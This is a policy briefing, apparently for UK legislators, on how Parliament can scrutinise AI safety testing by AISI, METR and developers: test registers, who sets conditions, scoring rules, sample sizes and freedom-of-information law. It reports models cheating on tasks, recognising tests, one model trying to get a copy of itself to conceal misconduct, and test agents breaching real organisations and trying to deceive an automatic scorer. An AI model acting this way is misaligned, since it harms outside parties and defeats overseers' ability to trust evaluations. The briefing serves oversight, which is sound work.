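MPs would gain most from a public register of tests. For each major model, AISI would record when it asked for access, whether the developer agreed, which version the developer supplied, and when testing began and ended. AISI could leave out results and methods, and wait until the model's release before publishing the entry. In the example of 100 models, MPs would then know which 50 AISI had tested and could see that ten results were missing. They would also see refusals, which matter because a developer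 that expects a bad result can decline the test. The dates and version are essential because without them a developer could get a favourable entry by giving AISI brief access to an old model.

The register would be more useful if AISI also reported every quarter how many serious findings it had made, how many the developers had fixed and how many models had gone on sale with at least one still unresolved. These totals would be almost no use to an attacker. Because there are so few models, MPs and journalists might work out which developer was responsible, but once a model is on sale its customers have a good claim to know.

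The most useful facts about an incident are the dates when it happened, when the developer discovered it and when the developer reported it. Developers should send these dates to AISI and the affected organisation through a named contact within 24 hours of discovery, and AISI should pass them to a committee. In the Medicare case, these dates would have shown the 83-day delay without exposing any detail of the attack.

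Ministers should also state when they have left something out, and why. In August 2026, American senators asked the Trump administration to explain its current policy within 30 days, in an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office. If the public reply mentions the annex, people who aren't allowed to read it will still know that the public account is incomplete. AISI could similarly label each figure it publishes as its own measurement, a developer's figure it has checked, or a developer's figure it has not checked.

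## What tests controlled by developers can prove

If AISI labels a figure as its own measurement, a committee knows who ran the test but not who chose the conditions. The developer may have decided which version of the model AISI received, how long AISI had to test it and which safeguards were on. These choices matter most when a test finds nothing wrong, because a model may fail to break into a practice network only because it was an early version or ran out of computing time. A successful break-in shows that the model is capable of it, whoever designed the network.

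### Who chooses the conditions

A developer can test its own model, hire a contractor to test it, or lend it to a government body on the developer's terms. An evaluator with a legal right of access, such as the AI Office, can demand a model. The table shows who decides what in each case.

| | Developer tests itself | Developer hires a contractor | Government body tests on the developer's terms | Evaluator has guaranteed access |
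|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Developer | Developer | Developer | Evaluator |
| Safeguards | Developer | Developer | Both, by agreement | Evaluator |
| Time | Developer | Developer, by contract | Mostly the developer, through its launch date | Evaluator, but the launch may come first |
| Tasks | Developer | Contractor and developer | Government body | Evaluator |
| Published findings | Developer | Usually the developer | Government body, within its confidentiality agreements | Evaluator, within confidentiality law |

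OpenAI controlled every condition of the hacking test that went wrong in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) says it chose the models, including an internal prototype, and made them less likely to refuse hacking requests. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also let the models do far more reasoning in some runs than its products allow. Those settings suit testing the limits of what a model can do, but nobody outside the company could have insisted on them.

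A contractor supplies tasks that the developer did not write. Irregular, a contractor for Anthropic, builds simulated networks for fictional businesses, while Anthropic provides the model and its instructions. In some of these tests, Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access when they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The earliest incidents date from April, but neither company noticed until July, and each seems to have relied on the other to check.

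AISI writes its own tasks and can switch off a developer's filters, but it tests whatever version the developer sends. In April it published results for Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, and later received a newer version. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, this newer version is stronger and is the one Anthropic gave its partners. AISI's first results therefore understated the capability of the model those partners were using. AISI had no version of Mythos 5.1 to test before its launch.

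METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, works on similar terms. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it the finished model, a version without safeguards, and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before answering. But METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its report (METR 2026). METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions at their request. OpenAI could still have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on such information, so METR warned readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight". METR had accepted the same approval clause for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

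The AI Office can insist on a particular version of a model. But developers can launch without waiting for its verdict, so it may find a fault only after millions of people have started using the model.

### How the scoring rule changes a result

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need. The horizon is not how long the model can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR estimates it from 228 software tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more, according to METR (2026).

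GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
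| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three estimates come from the same runs, yet the highest is about 24 times the lowest. Each rule for scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for software it never wrote. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is compatible with anything from under two days' work to more than five years'.

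METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the outside evaluator's main safety finding depended partly on the developer's own data.

A company that ran the same test itself could put 11.3 hours in its safety report and 270 hours in its advertising. It could also change the result before choosing a scoring rule by rewording the instructions, since METR thinks their wording affects how often a model cheats.

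### What ten attempts can show

Even when everyone agrees on the scoring, a small number of attempts leaves a lot of room for luck. Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step network attack in three out of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The newer version managed it in six out of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

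An exact 95% interval gives the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with such a result. For three successes in ten, the lower limit is the rate at which three or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would occur that often.

| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 successes in 10 | 30% | About 7% to 65% |
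| 6 successes in 10 | 60% | About 26% to 88% |
| 0 failures in 30 (hypothetical) | 0% | 0% to about 12% |

A minister could truthfully tell Parliament that the success rate doubled between the two versions of Mythos Preview, but a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time if the versions were equally capable and had nine successes between them. Other evidence makes a real improvement more likely. The newer version completed AISI's second simulated network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. Partial results also help, because they use more of the data than pass or fail. The first version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model at the time.

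The last row of the table matters for safeguards. Suppose a company reports that its model refused a dangerous request in all 30 attempts. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^30. That chance falls to 2.5% only when *p* reaches 11.6%, so the safeguard might still fail about one time in nine. (A one-sided limit, which ignores the possibility of overstating the rate, is 9.5%.) To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the company would need 299 attempts without a failure.

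These calculations also hold only if the attempts are independent and resemble real use. AISI's practice network had no active defenders, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so a real company might be harder to attack. But AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

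AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving at hacking, using a separate set of shorter tasks and a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens. In February 2026 it calculated that the length of task models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Leaving out one model at a time gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Liz Kendall's open letter in April put the figure at four months, and Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament in September that it was five. Both ministers were probably describing much the same estimate, not a slowdown in progress. The newest models had exceeded the trend. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them, so the test could no longer measure these models well.

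### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test will look safer than it is, however many times testers repeat the test. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models for covert actions, such as lying about a task or deliberately hiding relevant information. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports results from 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated environments. After training that taught the models explicit rules against deception, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's fell from 8.7% to 0.3%.

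But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. They had also designed the environments to elicit covert actions, so 13% is not an estimate of how often o3 deceived ordinary users.

Outsiders could not have made this measurement without reading the models' reasoning as well as their answers. METR had access to that reasoning in June and saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment too. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour. But it warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because the model might have learned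 to avoid detection.

### The incidents of summer 2026

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under test had acted against real people or organisations.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face | Six of 141,006 test runs affected three organisations | Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs |
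| When it happened | Mainly 11–13 July | From April | 25–28 July |
| Who discovered it | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 19–20 July | Anthropic, on 23–24 July | AISI's security team, on 28 July |
| Who disclosed it | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Anthropic, on 30 July | AISI, in early August |

Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. Two days later, an internal alert at OpenAI led its staff to trace the attack to the company's own models. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

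OpenAI's first explanation was also incomplete. The company said on 21 July that the models were looking for the solutions to their test. In August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that the agents had already found a way to produce answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board.

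The outside researchers could correct OpenAI because it gave them about 1,300 records of what the agents did, including their raw reasoning. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Forlini reported that OpenAI had asked the researchers to study only 7–13 July, although the events leading up to the attack began in May. OpenAI's own report left out its instructions to the agents, which a reader would need to judge how far the company had encouraged them.

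Anthropic started its search because of OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped its cyber tests on the first day and found all three incidents by the second. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because its oldest model had continued after recognising a real system, while its newest had stopped. It also warned that this was not a controlled comparison. The newest model's result comes from a single run, and by the method used above, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

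AISI detected its incident faster than either company. Its security team noticed unusual traffic three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes nine of the ten affected runs to Mythos 5, out of 43 in which AISI tested it, and one to GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35. But most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, so these figures do not show that Mythos 5 misbehaves about a fifth of the time.

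### Who answers for AISI's own test

In this case, AISI's own test exposed outsiders to a dangerous model, although AISI is supposed to warn the public about such models. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs its faulty instructions made the task look impossible within its intended limits. AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It also admitted that nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself, and that its general security monitoring had caught the problem instead.

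In his first public comments, Narayan blamed the models. He told The Indian Express in early August that they had taken "deliberate, deceptive actions" and that AISI had "caught it and stopped it quickly". His written statement to Parliament on 7 September was more balanced. In it, he listed AISI's incident alongside those of the companies and acknowledged that existing security practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". The National Cyber Security Centre recommends that practice, so the minister was in effect conceding that AISI had fallen short of the government's own advice.

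Narayan also told Parliament that the affected organisations had all met the cybersecurity standards in their countries. But Anthropic had reported that its models got in through basic security weaknesses, and on 30 July it was still trying to reach one of the three organisations. Both accounts may be true if the standards are low, but a committee should ask what the minister based his statement on. Onwurah's September letter to him about the Hugging Face attack, which the House of Commons published, did not mention AISI's incident.

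AISI set up the test, so it is responsible for containing the agents. Narayan answers to Parliament for the test, as he does for AISI's other work. The developers share some of the responsibility because they trained models that deceived people without being told to. AISI warned GitHub, the software platform where most of the activity took place, and contacted other affected parties. The courts would have to decide whether any of them could claim compensation.

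AISI investigated itself and published the results. It also said it intended to bring in METR for an independent review, although they had not yet agreed on the scope. Anthropic was also planning a METR review, and METR had already helped investigate OpenAI. Using the same reviewer would make the three incidents easier to compare, but it would leave much of the checking to one nonprofit that needs the developers' goodwill for its other work.

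In aviation, an investigator separate from the regulator would examine such a failure. AISI could do this when a company's test goes wrong, but not when its own does. The government has committed £115m to two programmes, one of which will build a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. That team could supply the technical skill, but it would also be part of the government. A committee should therefore receive the team's full report, in confidence if necessary, not just a minister's summary.

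### When to rely on developers' tests

Despite these failures, developers can run some tests that nobody else can. They know how they built the model, they can test every version during training, and they can fix a fault as soon as they find it. They can also search records on a scale that AISI could hardly match.

In Anthropic's review, only six of 141,006 runs involved a breach. An outsider who picked 30 of those runs at random would have had roughly a 0.13% chance of including any of the six, and would have had to examine about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Excluding developers from safety testing would therefore leave rare but serious problems undiscovered.

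Legislators can usually believe a developer that reports a serious fault in its own model, because it has little reason to invent one. They need more assurance when it says its model is safe. The developer should choose the tasks, scoring rule and number of attempts before it sees any results, and then report every attempt. Otherwise it could run a test five times and publish the best result. It should also keep complete records and let an outside evaluator choose which ones to rescore. The evaluator should be able to repeat some tests on the public version to check that it is the model the developer tested.

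The evaluator also needs the right to publish its conclusions. A developer can reasonably ask it to remove trade secrets, but if the two disagree about what counts as a secret, someone other than the developer should decide. METR's reports on OpenAI's models did not meet this condition, although OpenAI seems to have used its power with restraint.

According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in more depth, ideally through independent researchers. Employees should be able to report a missing test or incident without losing their jobs. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak whistleblower protection among ten gaps in the British system.

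### What to require beside a score

A legislature can ask for most of this information without seeing any secret test material. The table lists the facts that should accompany every reported score and what AISI published with its first result for Mythos Preview in April.

| Fact to require | AISI's first network-attack result for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and whether customers have the same one | Mythos Preview, without a label to distinguish it from the stronger version |
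| Who chose the version, the tasks and the testing period | AISI built the task; no information on the rest |
| Which safeguards were on | No information |
| Computing limit, and whether the model was still improving when it reached it | 100 million tokens per attempt; still improving |
| Attempts, successes and margin of error | 3 successes in 10; no margin of error for the success rate |
| How testers counted cheating | No information |
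| Any sign that the model recognised the test | No information |
| How the test differed from real conditions | No active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms |
| Who could edit or block the report | No information |

AISI was open about the weaknesses of its simulation but gave much less information about the terms on which it tested Mythos. Publishing the missing details would not show an attacker how to misuse the model, so AISI could include them in its next report without waiting for a new law.

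## Whether secret results can be scrutinised

AISI could publish the terms of its tests without helping an attacker, but a full evaluation report also contains working attack methods, details of unreleased products and advice to ministers. When Narayan refused to tell MPs which models AISI had tested, he cited "commercial and security sensitivities" together. Commercial and security reasons apply to different pages of a report and expire at different times, so a committee should ask which reason applies to each page.

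### What each reason protects

AISI has good reason to withhold the prompts that got past a chatbot's safeguards, the chatbot's answers and any unrepaired faults, because this information is dangerous in itself. That reason doesn't apply to how many attacks AISI tried or how many worked.

Publishing details of a flaw is often safe once the flaw has been fixed. NIST noted that in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of security improvements they had made because of work by CAISI and AISI. OpenAI described two faults in its ChatGPT agent and said it had fixed them within one business day. But a recipe for a toxin remains dangerous to publish even after the chatbot stops giving it out.

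Commercial confidentiality protects what a developer told AISI or let it see, such as training methods, source code and launch dates, because a rival could profit from them. A rival would gain much less from learning that a model already on sale had failed a safeguards test. The developer might lose customers if the result were published, but that is a poor reason to keep an accurate safety finding secret.

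The argument for protecting policy advice is that officials write less frankly if they expect their advice to be published. That argument applies to the options that AISI put to a minister, such as asking a developer to delay a launch, and to disagreements among officials. It does not apply to test scores, which are the same whatever the minister decides. Ministers can also waive this protection when it suits them, as Burnham did with AISI's letter in November.

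The government already tells some outsiders more than it tells the public. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on the risks from Mythos, according to the record on Westminster Brief. Ministers could brief selected members of Parliament in the same way.

### Committees that read secrets

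Legislators can examine secret material in an ordinary committee that meets in private, or in a special committee whose members have access to classified documents.

| | Who appoints members | Who can refuse material | What the committee may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons select committee in private session | The House, after elections within each party | The minister | Whatever it decides, usually after hearing requests for cuts |
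| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Each House, from the Prime Minister's nominees | A secretary of state | Everything except what the Prime Minister removes |
| US intelligence committees | Party leaders in each chamber | In practice, the president and the agencies | Unclassified findings, with secret ones in a classified annex |
| European Parliament committees | Parliament, on the political groups' proposals | The Commission, or whoever supplied the document | Conclusions without the classified details |

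A private session of a select committee is enough for most commercial secrets and policy advice, and it needs no new law. It is less suitable for classified material, which committee members do not routinely see.

The Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses. The Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, according to the Institute for Government's *The Intelligence and Security Committee*. The members elect their own chair, and in July 2020 they chose Julian Lewis over Chris Grayling, whom Boris Johnson had favoured. The Conservatives excluded Lewis from their parliamentary party for the rest of the year.

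Members of the Intelligence and Security Committee are bound by the Official Secrets Act and routinely see highly classified documents, according to the committee's website. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the committee can demand information from the agencies it oversees, but a secretary of state can withhold material that is too sensitive or that would properly be refused to an ordinary select committee. The committee cannot demand information about current operations, though ministers have often agreed to provide it. The Prime Minister can remove from the committee's reports anything that would harm the agencies' work. MPs usually can't tell from a minister's written answer whether it is incomplete, but when material is removed from a report, the committee must then state in the report that it is incomplete.

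Members of Congress have access to secrets because of their office, while their staff need security clearance. The National Security Act of 1947 requires the executive to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", but the president can limit notice of covert operations to eight congressional leaders. Unlike their British counterpart, the committees can start a procedure to publish classified information even if the president objects. The House committee used this procedure in 2018 for a memo about the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, and Trump allowed its release.

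The congressional intelligence committees oversee intelligence work, but CAISI is part of a measurement agency and leads unclassified evaluations, so it answers mainly to the science and commerce committees. If an intelligence agency tested a model for a classified purpose and CAISI had also evaluated it, neither set of committees would automatically see all the results.

The European Parliament has no standing committee of this kind for the AI Office. Its committees can ask the Commission for confidential documents under a 2010 agreement between the two institutions. Members usually read classified documents in a secure room, and they need security clearance for the most sensitive ones. The AI Office's secrets will mostly be commercial, and the same agreement allows Parliament and the Commission to decide how members may see that information too.

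### Whether the committee covers AISI

The Intelligence and Security Committee does not oversee AISI, at least on the wording of its remit. The list on its website covers the three intelligence agencies (MI5, MI6 and GCHQ), the National Cyber Force, Defence Intelligence, the Home Office's Homeland Security Group, and the Cabinet Office's National Security Secretariat and Joint Intelligence Organisation. The 2013 act also allows the committee to oversee other government security work, but only work specified in a memorandum of understanding with the Prime Minister.

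The committee rejects this narrow reading. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Press Notice* (2025) claims oversight of all intelligence and security activity across government, whether or not the memorandum mentions it, based on a promise ministers made while the act was going through Parliament. AISI's work would fall within that remit, since Kyle told Onwurah that the institute's new name reflected its focus on risks "with security implications", such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. But a ministerial promise gives the committee no power to demand AISI's papers.

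Earlier governments didn't keep the promise either. In December 2023 the committee complained that ministers had opposed adding several security teams to its remit, according to The Independent's *Sunak rebuked as PMs ‘dodged Intelligence and Security Committee since 2014’*. Two of those teams, which dealt with telecoms security and disinformation, were in DSIT. A 2025 contract notice on the government's Find a Tender service describes AISI as a directorate of the same department.

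AISI's move to the Cabinet Office does not by itself bring it under the committee's oversight. The committee covers two bodies there, but its 2023 complaint also named another Cabinet Office body, the investment security unit. The Prime Minister and the committee could add AISI to the memorandum without a new act. When asked about the state of the memorandum in April 2026, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that officials were working with the committee on "the best operating model for the future", according to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026).

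Adding AISI to the memorandum might make all of its work harder to discuss in public, because a minister who wanted to avoid Byrne's committee could say that AISI now answered to the Intelligence and Security Committee. The memorandum should therefore give the Intelligence and Security Committee oversight of only the classified part of AISI's work and state that other committees keep oversight of the rest.

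### The record of cleared committees

Members cleared to see secret material can change the law. The government had proposed to exempt the intelligence services automatically from an offence of helping to commit crimes abroad. The committee says it persuaded Parliament to replace this exemption with a narrower legal defence in the National Security Act 2023.

But the committee depends on the Cabinet Office, which controls its staff and money even though the committee oversees parts of that department. The committee's press officer had a Cabinet Office email address. Its office was supposed to have about 15 staff and £1.84m a year. For 2024/25 the Cabinet Office cut that to nine staff and £1.425m, while the organisations the committee oversees were spending £3bn a year more than in 2014. The committee said in 2025 that it had at times been unable to perform its statutory functions. Jarvis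 said in April that the department had agreed to the committee's request for more money and staff, so the shortage may ease. However, if AISI came under the committee now, AISI's own department would still control the committee's budget.

The agencies have also withheld evidence. In 2007 the committee published a fairly mild report on rendition, the secret transfer of terrorism suspects between countries. A later court case revealed that the committee had not received 42 relevant documents. It returned to the subject with stronger powers under the 2013 act. In 2018 it reported 232 cases in which British staff had continued to give questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected that a detainee was being mistreated. Theresa May, then Prime Minister, refused to let the committee question officers involved, and the committee ended the inquiry early.

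The US Senate's intelligence committee had more staff and persisted longer. From 2009 it investigated the CIA's detention and interrogation programme, and its staff searched more than six million pages. The CIA made them work in a building it had leased, on a computer network it had set up. In 2014 the agency's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed the committee's side of that network. The committee still published a summary of about 500 pages that December, but the full report, more than ten times as long, remains secret.

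Legislators who learn from classified material that a public statement is false may be unable to say so. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, in public whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong but could not say so, and the public found out only when Edward Snowden leaked documents that June. A cleared MP who knew that a minister had left out a serious AISI finding would face the same difficulty. Parliament could reduce it by letting cleared members say only whether a minister's public account is consistent with what they have read, which would rarely reveal a secret.

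### What the public can request

The British, American and European freedom of information laws all have exemptions that roughly match the three reasons for secrecy.

| Reason | UK Freedom of Information Act 2000 | US Freedom of Information Act | EU Regulation 1049/2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information | Section 24, national security; section 23, material from or about the security agencies | Exemption 1, properly classified information | Article 4(1), public security |
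| Commercial confidence | Section 43, commercial interests; section 41, information given in confidence | Exemption 4, trade secrets and confidential business information | Article 4(2), commercial interests |
| Policy advice | Section 35, the making of government policy | Exemption 5, internal advice | Article 4(3), decision-making |

**United Kingdom.** The Freedom of Information Act covers AISI because it is part of a government department. Under sections 24, 35 and 43, the department must disclose the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Section 23 has no such test and exempts anything that GCHQ supplied, even if it is harmless. GCHQ includes the National Cyber Security Centre, with which AISI works closely. Once ministers have made a policy decision, the department can no longer use section 35's exemption for policy-making to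 withhold the statistics behind it. AISI's success rates would arguably count as statistics.

A person who is refused information can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then appeal to a tribunal. Nobody seems to have taken a dispute over AISI's test results that far. DSIT's *FOI2024-00412* (2024) records a September 2024 request about the guests and budget for a conference that AISI had announced in San Francisco. The department released part of the information within a week, but guest lists are much easier to release than details of unrepaired faults.

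In the closest case on an evaluation, the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the commissioner let the Home Office rely on sections 35 and 41 to refuse a request for its evaluation of a pilot of AI tools for processing asylum applications. AISI could use the same arguments, though section 41 protects only information that somebody else supplied. AISI produces its own scores, so its department would have to rely on other exemptions or show that the scores revealed information a developer had supplied in confidence.

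A complaint to the Information Commissioner can also lead to the release of part of a document. In a case about the 2024 general election, DSIT withheld a whole report on national security grounds, then released a redacted version during the commissioner's investigation. The ICO (2025) accepted the redactions.

The case of Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in tax relief, is relevant to ministers who will not say whether AISI tested a model. In December 2023 he asked the tax authority, HMRC, whether its staff used chatbots on claims for research tax credits. HMRC first admitted it held relevant information but refused to release it. After Elsbury complained to the ICO, HMRC decided it should have refused to confirm or deny holding anything, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025). In *Thomas Elsbury v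 The Information Commissioner* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal ordered HMRC to say whether it held the information.

The ruling does not bind later tribunals, and HMRC could still refuse to hand over the contents. But ministers who have named some of the models AISI tested would struggle to argue that naming another is always harmful. However, Elsbury waited about 20 months for a ruling that entitled him to a yes or no answer, and by then a developer might have replaced its model several times.

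**United States.** The Supreme Court made it easier for the government to withhold commercial information in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount each shop received from the federal food stamp programme. Lower courts had required proof that disclosure would cause a business substantial competitive harm. The Court dropped that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. An unreleased model sent to CAISI under a confidentiality agreement would easily qualify. Since 2016, though, agencies have also had to foresee some harm from disclosure before withholding information, and courts are still working out what that means for business information.

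Exemption 4 covers only information that the government obtained from someone outside it. In 2010, in a case brought by Bloomberg, a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Reserve could not use the exemption to withhold records of its own emergency loans. CAISI's scores are also the government's own work, so it covers them only where they would reveal something the developer supplied. Exemption 5 protects advice given before a decision, but usually not the facts in that advice, and Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information. A requester therefore has a reasonable claim to at least part of the unclassified assessments that CAISI finished but did not publish after the White House halted publication in June 2026.

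Requests about the centre have so far mostly concerned politics and organisation, and neither of the two described here sought test results. In November 2023 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative nonprofit, asked NIST for the new institute's charter, funding sources and legal authority. It sued in January 2024. According to its complaint, which gives one side's account, NIST acknowledged the request within two days but missed the legal deadline of 20 working days for a decision (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, 2024). In March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, asked for the institute's messages to members of its industry consortium that contained words such as "misinformation" (Alliance Defending Freedom, 2025).

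**European Union.** The Commission must release a document whose disclosure would harm commercial interests or its decision-making if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, but this override does not apply to the exception for public security. Article 78 of the AI Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code, and information whose release would undermine an investigation. Article 78 probably does not exclude whole evaluation reports from the EU law on public access to documents, but no court has ruled on how the two laws interact.

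EU case law has precedents for both secrecy and disclosure. The EU's highest court lets the Commission presume that its files on state aid investigations are confidential, and the AI Office could claim the same for an open investigation. But in *PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency* (2020), the court let the regulator release a drug company's clinical study report because the company had not shown specifically how disclosure would harm it. An AI developer's safety report serves a similar purpose to a clinical study report, because the company writes it to satisfy a regulator that a product's risks are acceptable, and the people exposed to those risks have an interest in reading it.

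### Dividing one report

Suppose AISI spends three weeks testing a new chatbot before its release. It tries 40 attacks on the safeguards, and 12 of them extract useful help with a dangerous pathogen. AISI traces the successes to two faults, and the developer repairs one of them. GCHQ has warned that a hostile group is trying similar attacks. AISI advises the minister to ask for a delay, but the minister decides not to, and the chatbot goes on sale.

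| Part of the report | Who should see it first | When more people could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, test dates and conditions | Everyone, on release | – |
| 12 successes in 40 attacks | Everyone, on release | – |
| That one named fault is still open | Committee in private | After the repair, or after 90 days |
| The developer's account of how it trained the safeguards | Committee in private, if it needs it | When the developer agrees or the information is no longer valuable |
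| AISI's advice to delay, and the minister's reply | Committee in private | Soon after release, because the decision is over |
| The successful prompts | Cleared members | After the repair, if they no longer work on any model |
| The chatbot's instructions for handling the pathogen | Cleared members, only if they have to settle a dispute about the danger | Never |
| GCHQ's warning | Cleared members | When GCHQ no longer needs to protect its source |

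Customers would learn from the public version that about 30% of the attacks worked (95% interval roughly 17% to 47%). This would go further than AISI's Frontier AI Trends report. Trends are useful, but a hospital can't learn from them whether a particular chatbot went on sale with a known weakness. Byrne's committee could ask the minister in private why he had rejected the advice. Cleared members could check whether GCHQ's warning made that decision reckless or whether AISI had exaggerated the threat.

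The minister should not make the final decision on who sees which pages. If the advice to delay mentioned GCHQ's warning in one sentence, he could send the whole document only to the cleared members and so keep his own decision from everyone else. Officials should remove that sentence and give the rest to Byrne's committee. Each version should list the headings of the missing parts and the reason for each omission. The committee should be able to ask someone outside the department, such as a retired judge, to review the omissions.

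## Where legislators and judges get technical expertise

A retired judge could decide whether a minister had a proper reason to remove a page from an AISI report, but might need an engineer to say whether the fault described on that page had been fixed. Most of the people who could help work for AI companies, for the evaluation bodies, or for nonprofits that need the companies' permission to test models.

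### How much expertise oversight needs

Repeating a test takes the most expertise. To rerun AISI's 32-step network attack, a committee would need the model with its filters switched off, a copy of the simulated network and engineers who could run both safely. The computing would be relatively cheap. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, so ten attempts would cost at most $50,000 at an assumed average price of $50 per million tokens. But the committee would also have to contain the model, which AISI failed to do in July 2026.

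One or two people with experience of testing can criticise a test's design if they have a written account of the conditions. A statistician could explain to a committee in an afternoon that three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a wide range of success rates. A security engineer could explain how much easier the attack was because nobody was defending the network. Neither would need to see the dangerous parts of the report.

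Members don't need technical training to ask a question whose answer can be checked, but they do need to know what record would exist if the answer were true, such as a dated email, a version number or a test plan. Most oversight of AISI could start with such questions, with an adviser to help draft them and read the replies.

### Turning a broad question into checkable ones

On 4 September 2026 Onwurah asked Narayan what confidence the government had that developers were carrying out "sufficiently robust pre-deployment safety evaluations". Her letter, which the House of Commons published, doesn't define "robust" or name a model in that question. A minister could reply that he had a good deal of confidence, and nobody could prove him wrong. The committee could have asked these questions instead:

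| Question | What the committee could check the answer against |
|---|---|
| For each model that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released this year, when did AISI ask for access and when did it get it? | Release dates, and the companies' answers to the same question |
| Did AISI test the version that customers use? | Version labels in AISI's records and the developer's |
| Which tests had AISI planned but not finished by the release date? | AISI's dated test plan |
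| How many serious faults did AISI report, and how many remained open at release? | The developer's repair records and AISI's repeat tests |
| Before July, had anyone outside OpenAI checked that its test environments blocked internet access? | The checker's report and its date |
| What result would lead the government to ask a developer to delay a release? | The government's later decisions |

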